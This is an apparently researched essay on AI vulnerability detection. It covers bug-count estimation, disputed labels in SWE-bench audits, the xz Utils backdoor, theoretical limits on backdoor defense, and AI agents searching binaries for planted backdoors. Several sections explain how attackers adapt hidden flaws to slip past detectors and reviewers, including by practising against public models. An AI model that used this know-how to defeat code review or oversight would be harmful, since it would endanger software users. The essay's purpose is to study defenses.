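Comparing two separate searches of the same program can provide an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. Suppose the first search finds 60 flaws and the second finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The second search found half of the first search's 60, so its recall appears to be 50%. If so, its 50 finds are half of all the flaws, which makes 100 in total. Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different flaws, so an estimated 20 remain.

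The calculation assumes that the second search is no more likely to find a flaw on the first list than any other flaw, but both searches will usually find the easy ones. In the example below, each search finds 90% of the easier flaws and 10% of the harder ones, and chance alone determines which flaws in each group both searches find.

| Kind of flaw | True number | Found by each search | Found by both |
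|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Harder | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 82 |

The estimated total is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122. The searches found 118 different flaws between them, so only about four seem to remain, when in fact 82 do. In general, if p and q are the two searches' chances of finding a given flaw, the estimate tends towards

true number × mean(p) × mean(q) / mean(p × q).

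When the same flaws are hard for both searches, mean(p × q) is larger than mean(p) × mean(q), and the estimate is too low. Flaws that neither search can find don't affect the estimate. If the searches concentrate on different files, as Anthropic's agents did on purpose, they find few of the same flaws and the estimate is too high.

Forescout's numbers give an estimate of 99 × 82 / 33 = 246 flaws, of which the old and new research together found 148. This is only a rough illustration, because it assumes that the new search did as well on the three programs that weren't part of Forescout's earlier project as on the other seven. The scanning rules also drew on that project, which probably made the flaws it had found easier to rediscover and the estimate too low.

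Searches with AI are likely to share many blind spots. In HoF-Bench, all ten models missed the same ten CVEs in every pass. In their instructions for reporting security bugs, the Linux developers say that several researchers regularly find the same bug with AI at about the same time, often on the same day (Help Net Security, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, 2026). These researchers probably miss many of the same bugs too.

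By the end of OpenAI's ten-day analysis, Linux developers had already fixed 61 of the 948 flaws on its list, had fixes waiting for another 43, and were publicly discussing 299. If these groups don't overlap and none of the fixes or discussions came from OpenAI's own reports, other people had found 403 of the flaws, or 43%. They had probably found a smaller share of all such flaws in the code OpenAI examined, because many of them were using similar tools and so were likely to find the same flaws as OpenAI.

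### Evidence for and against easy-to-hard generalization

Anthropic says that it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and that the ability came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If the model learned mainly from ordinary programming tasks and then found flaws that experts had missed for decades, that would be an impressive case of transfer from easier to harder problems. The model couldn't have memorized the answers, because nobody knew about these flaws when it was trained.

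However, the statement doesn't establish how hard the training tasks were, and Anthropic hasn't published the training data. Companies often train models on programming tasks by rewarding them when their code passes tests, and these tasks can include debugging problems that few people could solve. If Anthropic did this, the tests would have supplied reliable labels for hard cases, so the model wouldn't have had to generalize from easy ones. Pretraining probably also included many published fixes for difficult vulnerabilities.

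Agents also ran the program during the search to test their suspicions. An agent that is wrong about most of its suspicions can still report only real bugs if it tests each one and drops those that fail. The published finds therefore show what a model can do with an oracle and many attempts, but not whether people can trust its first judgment. They also leave out runs that ended without a report, where nobody can tell whether the file was clean or the model missed something.

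OpenAI's 2,308 candidates come closest to testing first judgments, because the agents listed them before the next stage tried to trigger them. At least 75% were real, in a program that many experts and tools had already examined. That precision is much higher than that of the project-wide detectors Li, Jiang and colleagues studied, which produced mostly false reports. But a detector could reach 75% precision by reporting only the flaws that are easy for it to detect, and OpenAI's model may have trained on hard vulnerabilities whose labels came from running the code.

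These campaigns supply what earlier tests lacked: hard, reliably labeled bugs that were unknown when the model was trained. Researchers could train a detector only on easy bugs, record its judgment of each file without letting it run anything, and compare these judgments with what a later search confirms. The detector's recall on the confirmed flaws would directly measure easy-to-hard generalization, though this recall would probably be too high if the search relied on a similar model.

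## Unclear specifications and disputed bug labels

Running a program with a sanitizer can show that it writes outside its memory, which is almost always a fault. For most other behavior, running the program only shows what it does, and someone still has to decide whether that is a fault. Software researchers call this the test-oracle problem.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on test oracles and sorts them by the source of the oracle. Some oracles are formal specifications. Testers derive others from existing material, such as an earlier version of the program or its documentation, although documentation is often incomplete and ambiguous. Implicit oracles rely on knowledge that applies to nearly every program, such as the knowledge that a crash is an error. When none of these is available, a person has to judge the program's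 behavior. Barr and colleagues describe this as the usual situation in industry, but only 56 of the publications dealt with it.

The survey also calls an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A sanitizer is close to complete, because it rarely rejects correct behavior, but far from sound, because it recognizes only certain errors. Both definitions compare the oracle with a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer. This truth may not exist for some disputed bugs, and Barr and colleagues concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases.

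### How a bug report becomes a graded task

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, shows how much a label can depend on decisions that the original bug report doesn't mention. Its tasks come from issues, which are public reports of problems or requests, in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains how an issue becomes a task:

1. The benchmark's makers take an issue that a project's developers have resolved, together with the pull request that resolved it.
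2. They restore the code to its state before the fix.
3. They sort the project's tests into two groups. Tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code check whether a repair works. Tests that pass on both versions check that a repair breaks nothing else.
4. A model receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests or the developers' discussion, and edits the code.
5. The repair counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

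SWE-bench grades repairs rather than detection, but its tests reflect a judgment about what the program should do, and labeling a bug requires the same judgment.

That judgment is easy for some issues. A function in the mathematics library SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1) because it used a variable before giving it a value. The issue included the expression, and the test checks that the function now handles it.

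An issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn is harder. A user noticed that a method for processing text accepted a setting called "copy" but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. One reasonable programmer would call this a bug and make the method obey the setting, since a setting that does nothing misleads people. Another would say the method works as intended and the useless setting should be removed. They could disagree about the label even if they agreed about what every line does.

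The project's developers decided to retire the setting, so they made the program warn that "copy" was unused and would be removed in a later version. The hidden test requires this warning word for word, so it rejects any repair that makes the setting work or phrases the warning differently.

### What OpenAI's audits found

In 2024, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task. They rated how underspecified each description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid repairs. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid repairs. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and selected 500 of the rest as a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

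These are the shares of tasks that drew a serious complaint from at least one of three developers. To produce the 38.3% figure, each developer would have had to find only about 15% of the descriptions underspecified if their complaints were independent, but 38.3% if all three always agreed. The figure therefore depends partly on how much the developers disagreed, and OpenAI acknowledges that it probably threw out some sound tasks.

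The strict filter still let many flawed tasks through. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported on 138 of the 500 tasks, none of which its o3 model had solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, although three developers had approved each one in 2024. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name missing from the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One SymPy task described a single problem but tested for three, because the original pull request had fixed all three.

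OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 struggled with them, so they aren't a representative sample, but this makes the result more relevant to easy-to-hard generalization. The flawed tasks are only 16% of the whole benchmark but more than half of the tasks that looked hard. Once a model can solve most of the sound tasks, bad labels cause a growing share of its remaining failures. Researchers who rank cases by how often models fail will therefore rank many disputed cases as hard, and the resulting drop in accuracy can look like a failure to extrapolate.

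Success on such tasks can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, "edit_only", which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered when Django had introduced the parameter, so it didn't have to infer what the developers had decided.

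OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but retracted the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each, and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). Neither count includes any broken tasks that the filter missed.

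Some of the broken tasks instead had tests so weak that a partial repair could pass. Barr and colleagues call such tests unsound, and call tests that require a particular function name incomplete. The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, these models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

### Bug reports that were not about bugs

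Researchers who collect bugs from a project's history depend on similar judgments, because they have to trust that reports filed as bugs describe actual bugs. To check this, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, reread 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects and classified each by the work developers had done to resolve it. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% were about something else, such as a new feature, better performance or a correction to the documentation. On average, 39% of the files that the records marked as defective had never had a bug, with the share ranging from 21% to 70% across projects.

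After Herzig had read every report, Just reread the 3,093 that seemed to be in the wrong category, without seeing Herzig's new choice. They disagreed on 340 of these, or 11%, and settled those cases together. Nobody rechecked the reports whose category Herzig had kept, so the researchers regard their error rates as lower bounds.

However, that is true only under the rules Herzig and colleagues used, some of which are debatable. They always counted a crash from a null pointer as a bug. But they counted a change that brought an existing feature into line with its documentation as an improvement, although many programmers would call the mismatch a bug. They also reclassified a report that the program Jackrabbit could use too much memory with a certain database, because they judged that the program contained no defect. A user whose server had run out of memory might still call that a bug. They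 accept that other rules would give different results.

The suspected main cause of mislabeled bug reports is a difference in perspective between users and developers. Users tend to report anything that falls short of their expectations as a bug, many tracking systems select "bug" by default, and developers rarely correct the category after solving the problem. Developers also disagree among themselves about what a bug is.

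### Vulnerabilities that don't cause a crash

Many security flaws also depend on what somebody intended. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an AI search system called NOVA. Zou (2026), in *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, reports that it produced 14,090 findings in 3,915 open-source projects within two months. About 8% were in categories that fuzzers handle well, such as memory errors and exhausted resources. The other 92% included code injection, access to files outside a permitted directory, and missing permission checks. Access control flaws were the most common type in PHP, Java and Python programs.

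This count comes from a vendor that sells protection against such flaws. Help Net Security points out that Unit 42 has not named any affected project, published a CVE or said when it reported any of the flaws. Only 85 findings matched public records, most of which appeared after NOVA had found the flaw. The total also seems to include 4,141 cases in which an application merely uses a flawed package. Without these, there would be about 9,900 findings.

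NOVA tests its findings by replaying a working demonstration in a clean environment. For code injection, this is almost as good as a sanitizer, since hardly any program should let strangers run their own commands. For a missing permission check, the demonstration may prove that one user can open another user's file, but it can't prove that this is wrong, because many programs let colleagues read each other's files on purpose. Training data built from such demonstrations would record behavior reliably, but its labels might not be reliable. The lack of a simple check may also help explain why Forescout's system did worse on logic flaws than on memory errors.

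### Documented, conventional and undecided intent

Code often doesn't show what its developers intended, but a bug label can still be clear, as when an accounting service lets any logged-in user open any invoice by entering its number.

The intent may be documented outside the code. If the manual says that only the finance department may see invoices, the code and the manual together are enough to decide the label. A detector only needs to learn that a program should do what its documentation describes, and easy examples can teach that. It still has to find the right passage and notice when the passage is out of date. Sometimes it has no access to the information it needs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding tasks whose instructions depend on private channels or unwritten conventions. In one task, the entire instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required the program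 to support an unrelated operator.

Without a manual, convention may determine whether a behavior is a bug. If the invoices belong to different customers, almost everyone expects the service to keep them private. A detector can learn this from simple programs with private records and apply it to a large one. It must still recognize which convention applies, because a website about public spending might publish invoices deliberately. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its agents access to each project's code so that they could distinguish true underspecification from ambiguity that nearby code and local conventions resolve.

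Finally, it may be clear what a program does even though nobody has decided whether to count it as a bug or a feature. Suppose an employee moves to another department and can still open the invoices she wrote in her old one. The manual doesn't cover this, companies handle it differently, and the service's developers have never thought about it.

A detector can extrapolate from easy cases to hard ones only if the labeling rule stays the same. When intent is documented or conventional, the rule can stay the same as long as the detector has the relevant documents and enough of the program to tell which convention applies. Cases are then hard because the detector must find and combine information, as it must in large programs. When intent is undecided, there is no label to extrapolate to. If half of competent programmers would call the employee's access a bug, any verdict will conflict with half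 of them, no matter how many easy examples the detector has learned from.

In the general bound on extrapolation, such disputes raise λ, the lowest combined error of any single detector. Suppose programmers split evenly on 30% of the hard cases, and one randomly chosen programmer labels each case. Then λ is at least 15%, even if some detector judges every other case perfectly.

The detector might learn to predict what the developers will decide, for example that developers of established libraries prefer to retire a broken setting rather than change how existing programs behave. Such predictions could be useful, but the outcome can depend on discussions that haven't taken place. In the scikit-learn case, the developers settled on the exact wording of the warning only after some discussion in the pull request. A detector trained on such decisions would also learn not to flag whatever developers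 usually tolerate, which is a poor standard for oversight.

The usual way to get reliable labels is to discard disputed cases, which makes undecided cases harder to recognize. OpenAI, for example, removed a task from SWE-bench Verified if any of the three developers reviewing it had a serious complaint. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a detector trained only on the remaining cases never sees an example where the right answer is that nobody has decided whether the behavior is a bug.

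### Asking instead of guessing

A detector could report that the intent is unclear and ask for clarification instead of labeling the code "faulty" or "not faulty". People may be able to label reliably whether the intent is clear even when they can't agree on whether the code is faulty, much as CriticGPT's raters agreed most on whether a critique mentioned a known bug. OpenAI has published the developers' ratings for all the SWE-bench tasks they reviewed, including the discarded ones, so examples of unclear intent already exist.

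Most of the evidence on whether models ask clarifying questions comes from tasks where they write code rather than review it. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that models struggled to distinguish complete issues from ones that lacked information. When they asked about incomplete issues, their results improved by up to 74% compared with not asking.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice gaps in a task while they work on it. The researchers put three to five gaps in each of 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks by removing a necessary value, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. The models could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. On the programming tasks, the four models identified between 23.5% and 36.2% of the gaps. They solved 67% to 85% of these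 tasks when they had all the information from the start, but only 1% to 9% when they had to decide what to ask.

The fall in solved tasks exaggerates the problem, because a model had to resolve every gap to succeed. With an average of 3.8 gaps per task and a 36% chance of noticing each, a model would find them all about 2% of the time. Still, these models missed most of the gaps, and many of their questions were irrelevant, including nearly three quarters of those Claude Opus 4.6 asked on the programming tasks.

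A model could find more gaps by asking about everything, but people would soon stop answering. Trinh and colleagues therefore use a score that combines the share of gaps found with the share of questions that are relevant. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%. When they rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for asking well, it found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database tasks, which suggests that models can learn a general ability to recognize missing information.

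Newer models do well when told to ask clarifying questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based the 100 tasks in *SWE-Clar* on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. Nine models questioned a simulated client about an incomplete request, then wrote the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every test in 67% of the tasks. The other models' software did so in 39% to 63% of the tasks. However, the models had instructions to clarify critical details before starting, so the scores don't measure how often they would have noticed the gaps by themselves.

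In both benchmarks, somebody always had the answer. Trinh and colleagues required every gap to have a single, unambiguous resolution, and the client in *SWE-Clar* answered from a complete list of requirements. The tests therefore cover requirements that have been decided but that the model hasn't seen, and don't show whether a model can recognize when a requirement hasn't been decided.

When nobody has decided what a program should do in some case, there is no right label to find yet, but a question can prompt someone to decide. This would help oversight because a person would choose the program's behavior before an AI system's guess became the default. Researchers could test detectors by showing the same suspected flaws separately to several developers of a project. A good detector would ask about the flaws the developers disagreed on and give a verdict on the rest.

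## The xz Utils backdoor and flaws hidden on purpose

A backdoor is a hidden function that gives access to anyone who knows its secret trigger. Unlike accidental bugs, backdoors are meant to escape review. The best-documented recent case is in xz Utils, a compression library that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

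### A helpful contributor and a slow login

Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how somebody using the name Jia Tan took over much of the work. Tan's first patch, sent in October 2021, was harmless, and many useful ones followed. In spring 2022, strangers on the project's mailing list complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over control. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker probably invented these people. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published their first release.

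Tan released the backdoor in version 5.6.0 on February 24, 2024, and again in version 5.6.1 two weeks later. It let the attacker run any command on an affected Linux server without logging in, through OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote logins. OpenSSH doesn't itself use xz, but Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the xz library.

Andres Freund, who isn't a security researcher, found the backdoor because it slowed down logins. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that a login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 on a development version of Debian. A tool that checks programs for memory errors had also produced puzzling warnings. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of xz, then traced the problem to xz itself. He published his findings on March 29,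 five weeks after the first affected release. By then, mostly test versions of Linux distributions had adopted it.

### The code people reviewed and the code they installed

People who review an open-source project usually read its public repository, which records every change. But distributions often build the program from a separate release archive that a maintainer prepares. These archives normally contain extra files from the packaging process, so a difference between the archive and the repository isn't suspicious by itself.

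Freund found that one part of the backdoor was only in the archives. In *xz backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms that Tan created and signed the archives, and that the code that activated the backdoor was never in the repository. The rest of the backdoor was in the repository, in data files that reviewers had no reason to read as code, and it was harmless without the activating code.

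A detector could therefore have judged every line of code in the repository correctly and still missed the backdoor, because the code people installed differed from the code in the repository. A detector that is given one function without its callers has a similar problem. In both cases, a better model doesn't help, because the decisive information isn't in its input.

### Why average accuracy guarantees nothing

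The number of conditions needed to trigger a bug, the path length and the program size are properties of the code, so they stay the same whoever reviews it. How well a flaw is hidden also depends on the reviewers, and an attacker can adjust the flaw to get past them. OpenAI's contractors did a mild version of this when they checked that a critic missed the bugs they had planted.

A detector that misses only 1% of natural flaws can miss all of an attacker's if the attacker chooses flaws that it misses. A lower miss rate can be guaranteed only if there is a limit on how selective the attacker can be. If no flaw is more than w times as common among the attacker's flaws as among natural ones, the detector misses at most w × 1% of the attacker's flaws. With w = 10, that is 10%. An attacker who draws only from the missed flaws, in their natural proportions, has w = 100, so the bound is 100%. The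 value of w can't be inferred from the detector's average performance on natural flaws.

Raising the detector's recall to 99.9% still helps somewhat, because the attacker has to search about ten times as long for a flaw that the detector misses. Training the detector on hidden flaws that people have discovered also helps, until the attacker searches again. Keeping the detector secret helps only if it misses different flaws from the detectors that attackers can practice on. The HoF-Bench results suggest that models tend to miss the same flaws, so practicing on a public model may be enough to find one that a secret detector misses.

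#### Two earlier tests of human reviewers

Programmers have long competed at hiding flaws on purpose. Scott Craver of Binghamton University founded the Underhanded C Contest, in which entrants write innocent-looking code that secretly does harm, for example by miscounting votes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* describes the 2015 contest, which Linus Åkesson won with a program that could make an inspector accept a fake nuclear warhead as real. The judging criteria included brevity, readability and how plausibly the author could pass the flaw off as a mistake. Winning programs are therefore short and easy to read, and their flaws would rate as easy by most of the measures researchers use for accidental bugs. An author who can plausibly claim to have made a mistake may also keep the reviewers'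 trust after the flaw is discovered and be able to try again.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tried something similar on the developers of the Linux kernel, without asking them. They sent patches under false names to see whether flawed changes would pass review. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologizes for the project and counts four such patches, one of which turned out to be valid. It says the patches "were stopped" before passing review, which leaves open whether reviewers noticed the flaws or the researchers withdrew the patches. Even if reviewers caught all three flawed patches, a sample of three is compatible with attackers succeeding as much as 63% of the time.

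The aftermath shows how hard it is to judge intent. In April 2021, the university sent more patches of poor quality, and a leading kernel developer took them for another deception. Machek (2021) objected in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* that there had been no deception that year. By then, the developers had begun re-examining the university's earlier contributions. According to a reader's comment on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), 85 people helped.

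### A game between an attacker and a defender

Since averages guarantee nothing here, a guarantee has to hold against every attacker that the rules allow. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when such guarantees exist. They had machine learning models in mind, but their results are about functions that answer yes or no, which can also be ordinary programs. They define a game:

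1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original program from an agreed class.
2. Chance picks one input from this distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered program from the same class. It must answer the trigger differently from the original, but the two may differ on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original program with a random input or the altered program with the trigger. The defender can read the program and run it, and has to say which case it is.

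The defender therefore only has to recognize the trigger when it arrives. Finding a backdoor in advance is harder, and Christiano and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that doing so can be computationally infeasible in machine learning models.

#### With unlimited computation

A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every game if and only if ε is small compared with 1/V. V is the VC dimension of the class of programs, the largest number of inputs on which programs in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The rules described earlier, which label everything to the left of a cutoff on a line as faulty, have a VC dimension of 1, because with two points, no cutoff labels only the right-hand one as faulty.

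The defender predicts how the original program would answer the input in question. To do this, it runs the program it received on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and learns from the answers. If ε is one in a million, that means 200,000 inputs, and there is at most about a 20% chance that the two programs differ on any of them. The defender repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote among the predictions. If the vote contradicts the received program's answer, the input is probably the trigger.

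The proof guarantees that the defender wins at least 99.8% of games when V = 100, but it guarantees no better than chance when V = 1,000,000. In a simple class, a program that differs from a normal one on so few inputs has to be unusual, so the defender can detect it with the vote. A rich class contains many programs that differ from each other on just a few inputs, and the defender can't tell which of them is the original.

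All of this depends on the trigger being picked at random after the attacker has chosen the original program. Suppose every program in the class answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an original that answers yes to the trigger and an altered program that answers yes to some other random input. Whether given the original or the altered program, the defender would almost always see a program that answers no to the input at hand and yes to one unrelated input. No method could do better than guessing, even though V is only 1 for this class.

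Real attackers choose their own triggers, and they often want a random secret so that nobody else can use the backdoor. Such a secret isn't drawn at random from ordinary inputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover a case like xz.

#### With realistic computation

The method above also takes exponential time, but much faster methods exist for some classes. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If every input is equally likely, a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints needs 30 or more questions for at most about one input in a million. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to be at the end of such a long series, so the defender can detect it by counting the questions. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples also has an efficient defense.

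Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defense exists for programs in general, given two assumptions from cryptography. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient procedure can rewrite programs so thoroughly that no efficient method can tell which of two equivalent programs a rewritten version came from. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2021 construction of such a procedure from well-studied assumptions. Under these two assumptions, the attacker can change a program's answer to a single input, and no defender whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input can do noticeably better than a coin toss. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win.

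The theorem shows that some backdoors defeat every efficient defender, not that typical ones do. The original program in the proof gives answers that look random to anyone without a secret key, so the defender can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Ordinary software usually has a purpose that makes some answers plainly wrong. For example, a login program shouldn't admit a stranger. A project can also refuse code that nobody can read, while the defender in the game has to judge any program it receives.

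Christiano and colleagues point out that their construction would fail if the defender had the original program's secret key. Knowing how a program was made can make an infeasible problem easy, which is a theoretical argument for checking how software is built as well as what it contains.

### What attackers have to do besides hiding

To be useful to an attacker, a backdoor must do something, such as open a file or start another program. This requires system calls, which are requests to the operating system that other software can record. *ROSA* (2025) used this idea to search existing programs for backdoors by fuzzing, and came with the first open collection of backdoors for testing such tools. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) extended the approach to new code changes with a tool called Lily.

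Lily fuzzes the new version of a program for ten minutes and records which kinds of system calls each input causes. It raises an alarm only if a combination of these kinds never occurs in the new version's regular tests and the old version doesn't produce it on the same input. It then points to the changed lines responsible. For a real 2011 backdoor in a file server, this narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

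The researchers tested Lily on 13 programs with real and artificial backdoors:

| | Single changes | Whole releases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that detected the backdoor | 90% | 83% |
| Runs with a false alarm on safe code | 0.2% | 4.3% |

At these rates, checking 10,000 safe changes would produce about 20 false alarms, few enough for people to investigate. But nobody designed the test backdoors to get past Lily, which weakens the result. Kokkonis and colleagues discuss several ways an attacker might try to do so, and they claim only to make attacks harder. They list three historical attacks that Lily would probably have stopped, and xz isn't among them. Lily can observe a backdoor's effect only after triggering it, and random inputs will hardly ever match a secret that only the attacker knows.

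A backdoor's side effects can reveal it even when nobody triggers it. The xz backdoor did slow preparatory work whenever the login program started, which caused the delay that Freund noticed. The attacker knew about the memory warnings and released version 5.6.1 partly to stop them, but overlooked or accepted the delay. Attackers can't easily avoid every side effect because they can't foresee what people will measure. But side effects are a weak basis for oversight, since a more careful attacker might have avoided the delay, and someone less curious than Freund might have ignored it.

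Changing how software is built can also make such attacks harder. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the public source gets exactly the same file, so a mismatch reveals that somebody added something. After the discovery, Arch Linux began building xz directly from the repository, and the operating system Haiku switched to snapshots of it, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. Either practice would have left out the part that activated this backdoor. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* goes further and proposes several reviewers for each module and a verifiable record of where it came from. An attacker could instead put the whole backdoor in the repository, but would then have to get it past the people who read the source.

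Independent implementations help for a similar reason. If two teams write the same function separately and a program compares their results, an attacker has to corrupt both or risk a visible disagreement. Even small differences between systems can limit an attack. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS hadn't modified OpenSSH in the way the xz attack required, so their servers weren't exposed. Developers elsewhere were already removing the link between OpenSSH and xz for unrelated reasons, which may have forced the attacker to hurry.

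An attack that has to pass five independent checks, each with a 30% chance of catching it, gets through all five only 17% of the time. This calculation works only for checks where the attacker can't test the attack against them beforehand. A public detector that the attacker has already tried adds almost no protection, even if its recall on natural flaws is high.

### AI systems looking for planted backdoors

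Language models can read compiled programs as well as source code, which matters when the two might not match. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) had models compare the compiled xz library from version 5.6.0 with an earlier version and summarize the differences. GPT-5 correctly called the changes malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged the changes harmless from its own summaries but recognized the backdoor from GPT-5's. The test used a famous backdoor that had already been discovered, with a clean version for comparison, so it shows little about how models would do on unknown backdoors.

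Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, instead added new backdoors to open-source servers, compiled the programs, and gave AI agents standard tools for analyzing machine code but not the source code. To succeed, an agent usually had to identify the function that contained the backdoor. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 49% of tasks. Across all the models, 28% of the answers on clean programs were false alarms. The researchers hadn't tried hard to hide the backdoors and expected a skilled human analyst to find them fairly easily.

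In later results from Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% of the backdoors at its highest reasoning setting, with no false alarms. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so a perfect record on its clean programs doesn't show that an agent could search thousands of programs without false alarms. But the best score has risen quickly, from 21% for a model from March 2025 to 49% for one from February 2026, and the ranking doesn't include the strongest current models.

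In one of the failures, Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran a command, but decided that this was a normal feature of the program. The command came from a message that any client could send, but Opus never checked its origin. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes a similar failure with source code. An AI reviewer correctly described two changes that together weakened a login system, but took them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience. Both models found the relevant code but misjudged its purpose, so asking the author or checking the documentation might have helped, but better search wouldn't have.

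Wang and colleagues had AI agents plant 208 attacks in ten open-source projects, and ran each one to confirm that it worked and that the program still passed its own tests. Six AI review systems detected roughly 40% to 80% of the attacks when each was contained in a single change, and generally fewer when they were presented less openly. Most of the reviewing models were small or from early 2026, so the best current ones would probably do better.

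However, although the flaws in these tests were planted on purpose, few were chosen because a particular detector had missed them. Only eight of the 208 attacks drew on earlier feedback from a reviewer, and Grabowski and colleagues left their backdoors fairly visible. Recall against a persistent attacker could be much lower than the reported detection rates. To measure it, researchers would have to let skilled attackers revise their flaws after each rejection, and report how many attempts it took to get one accepted.
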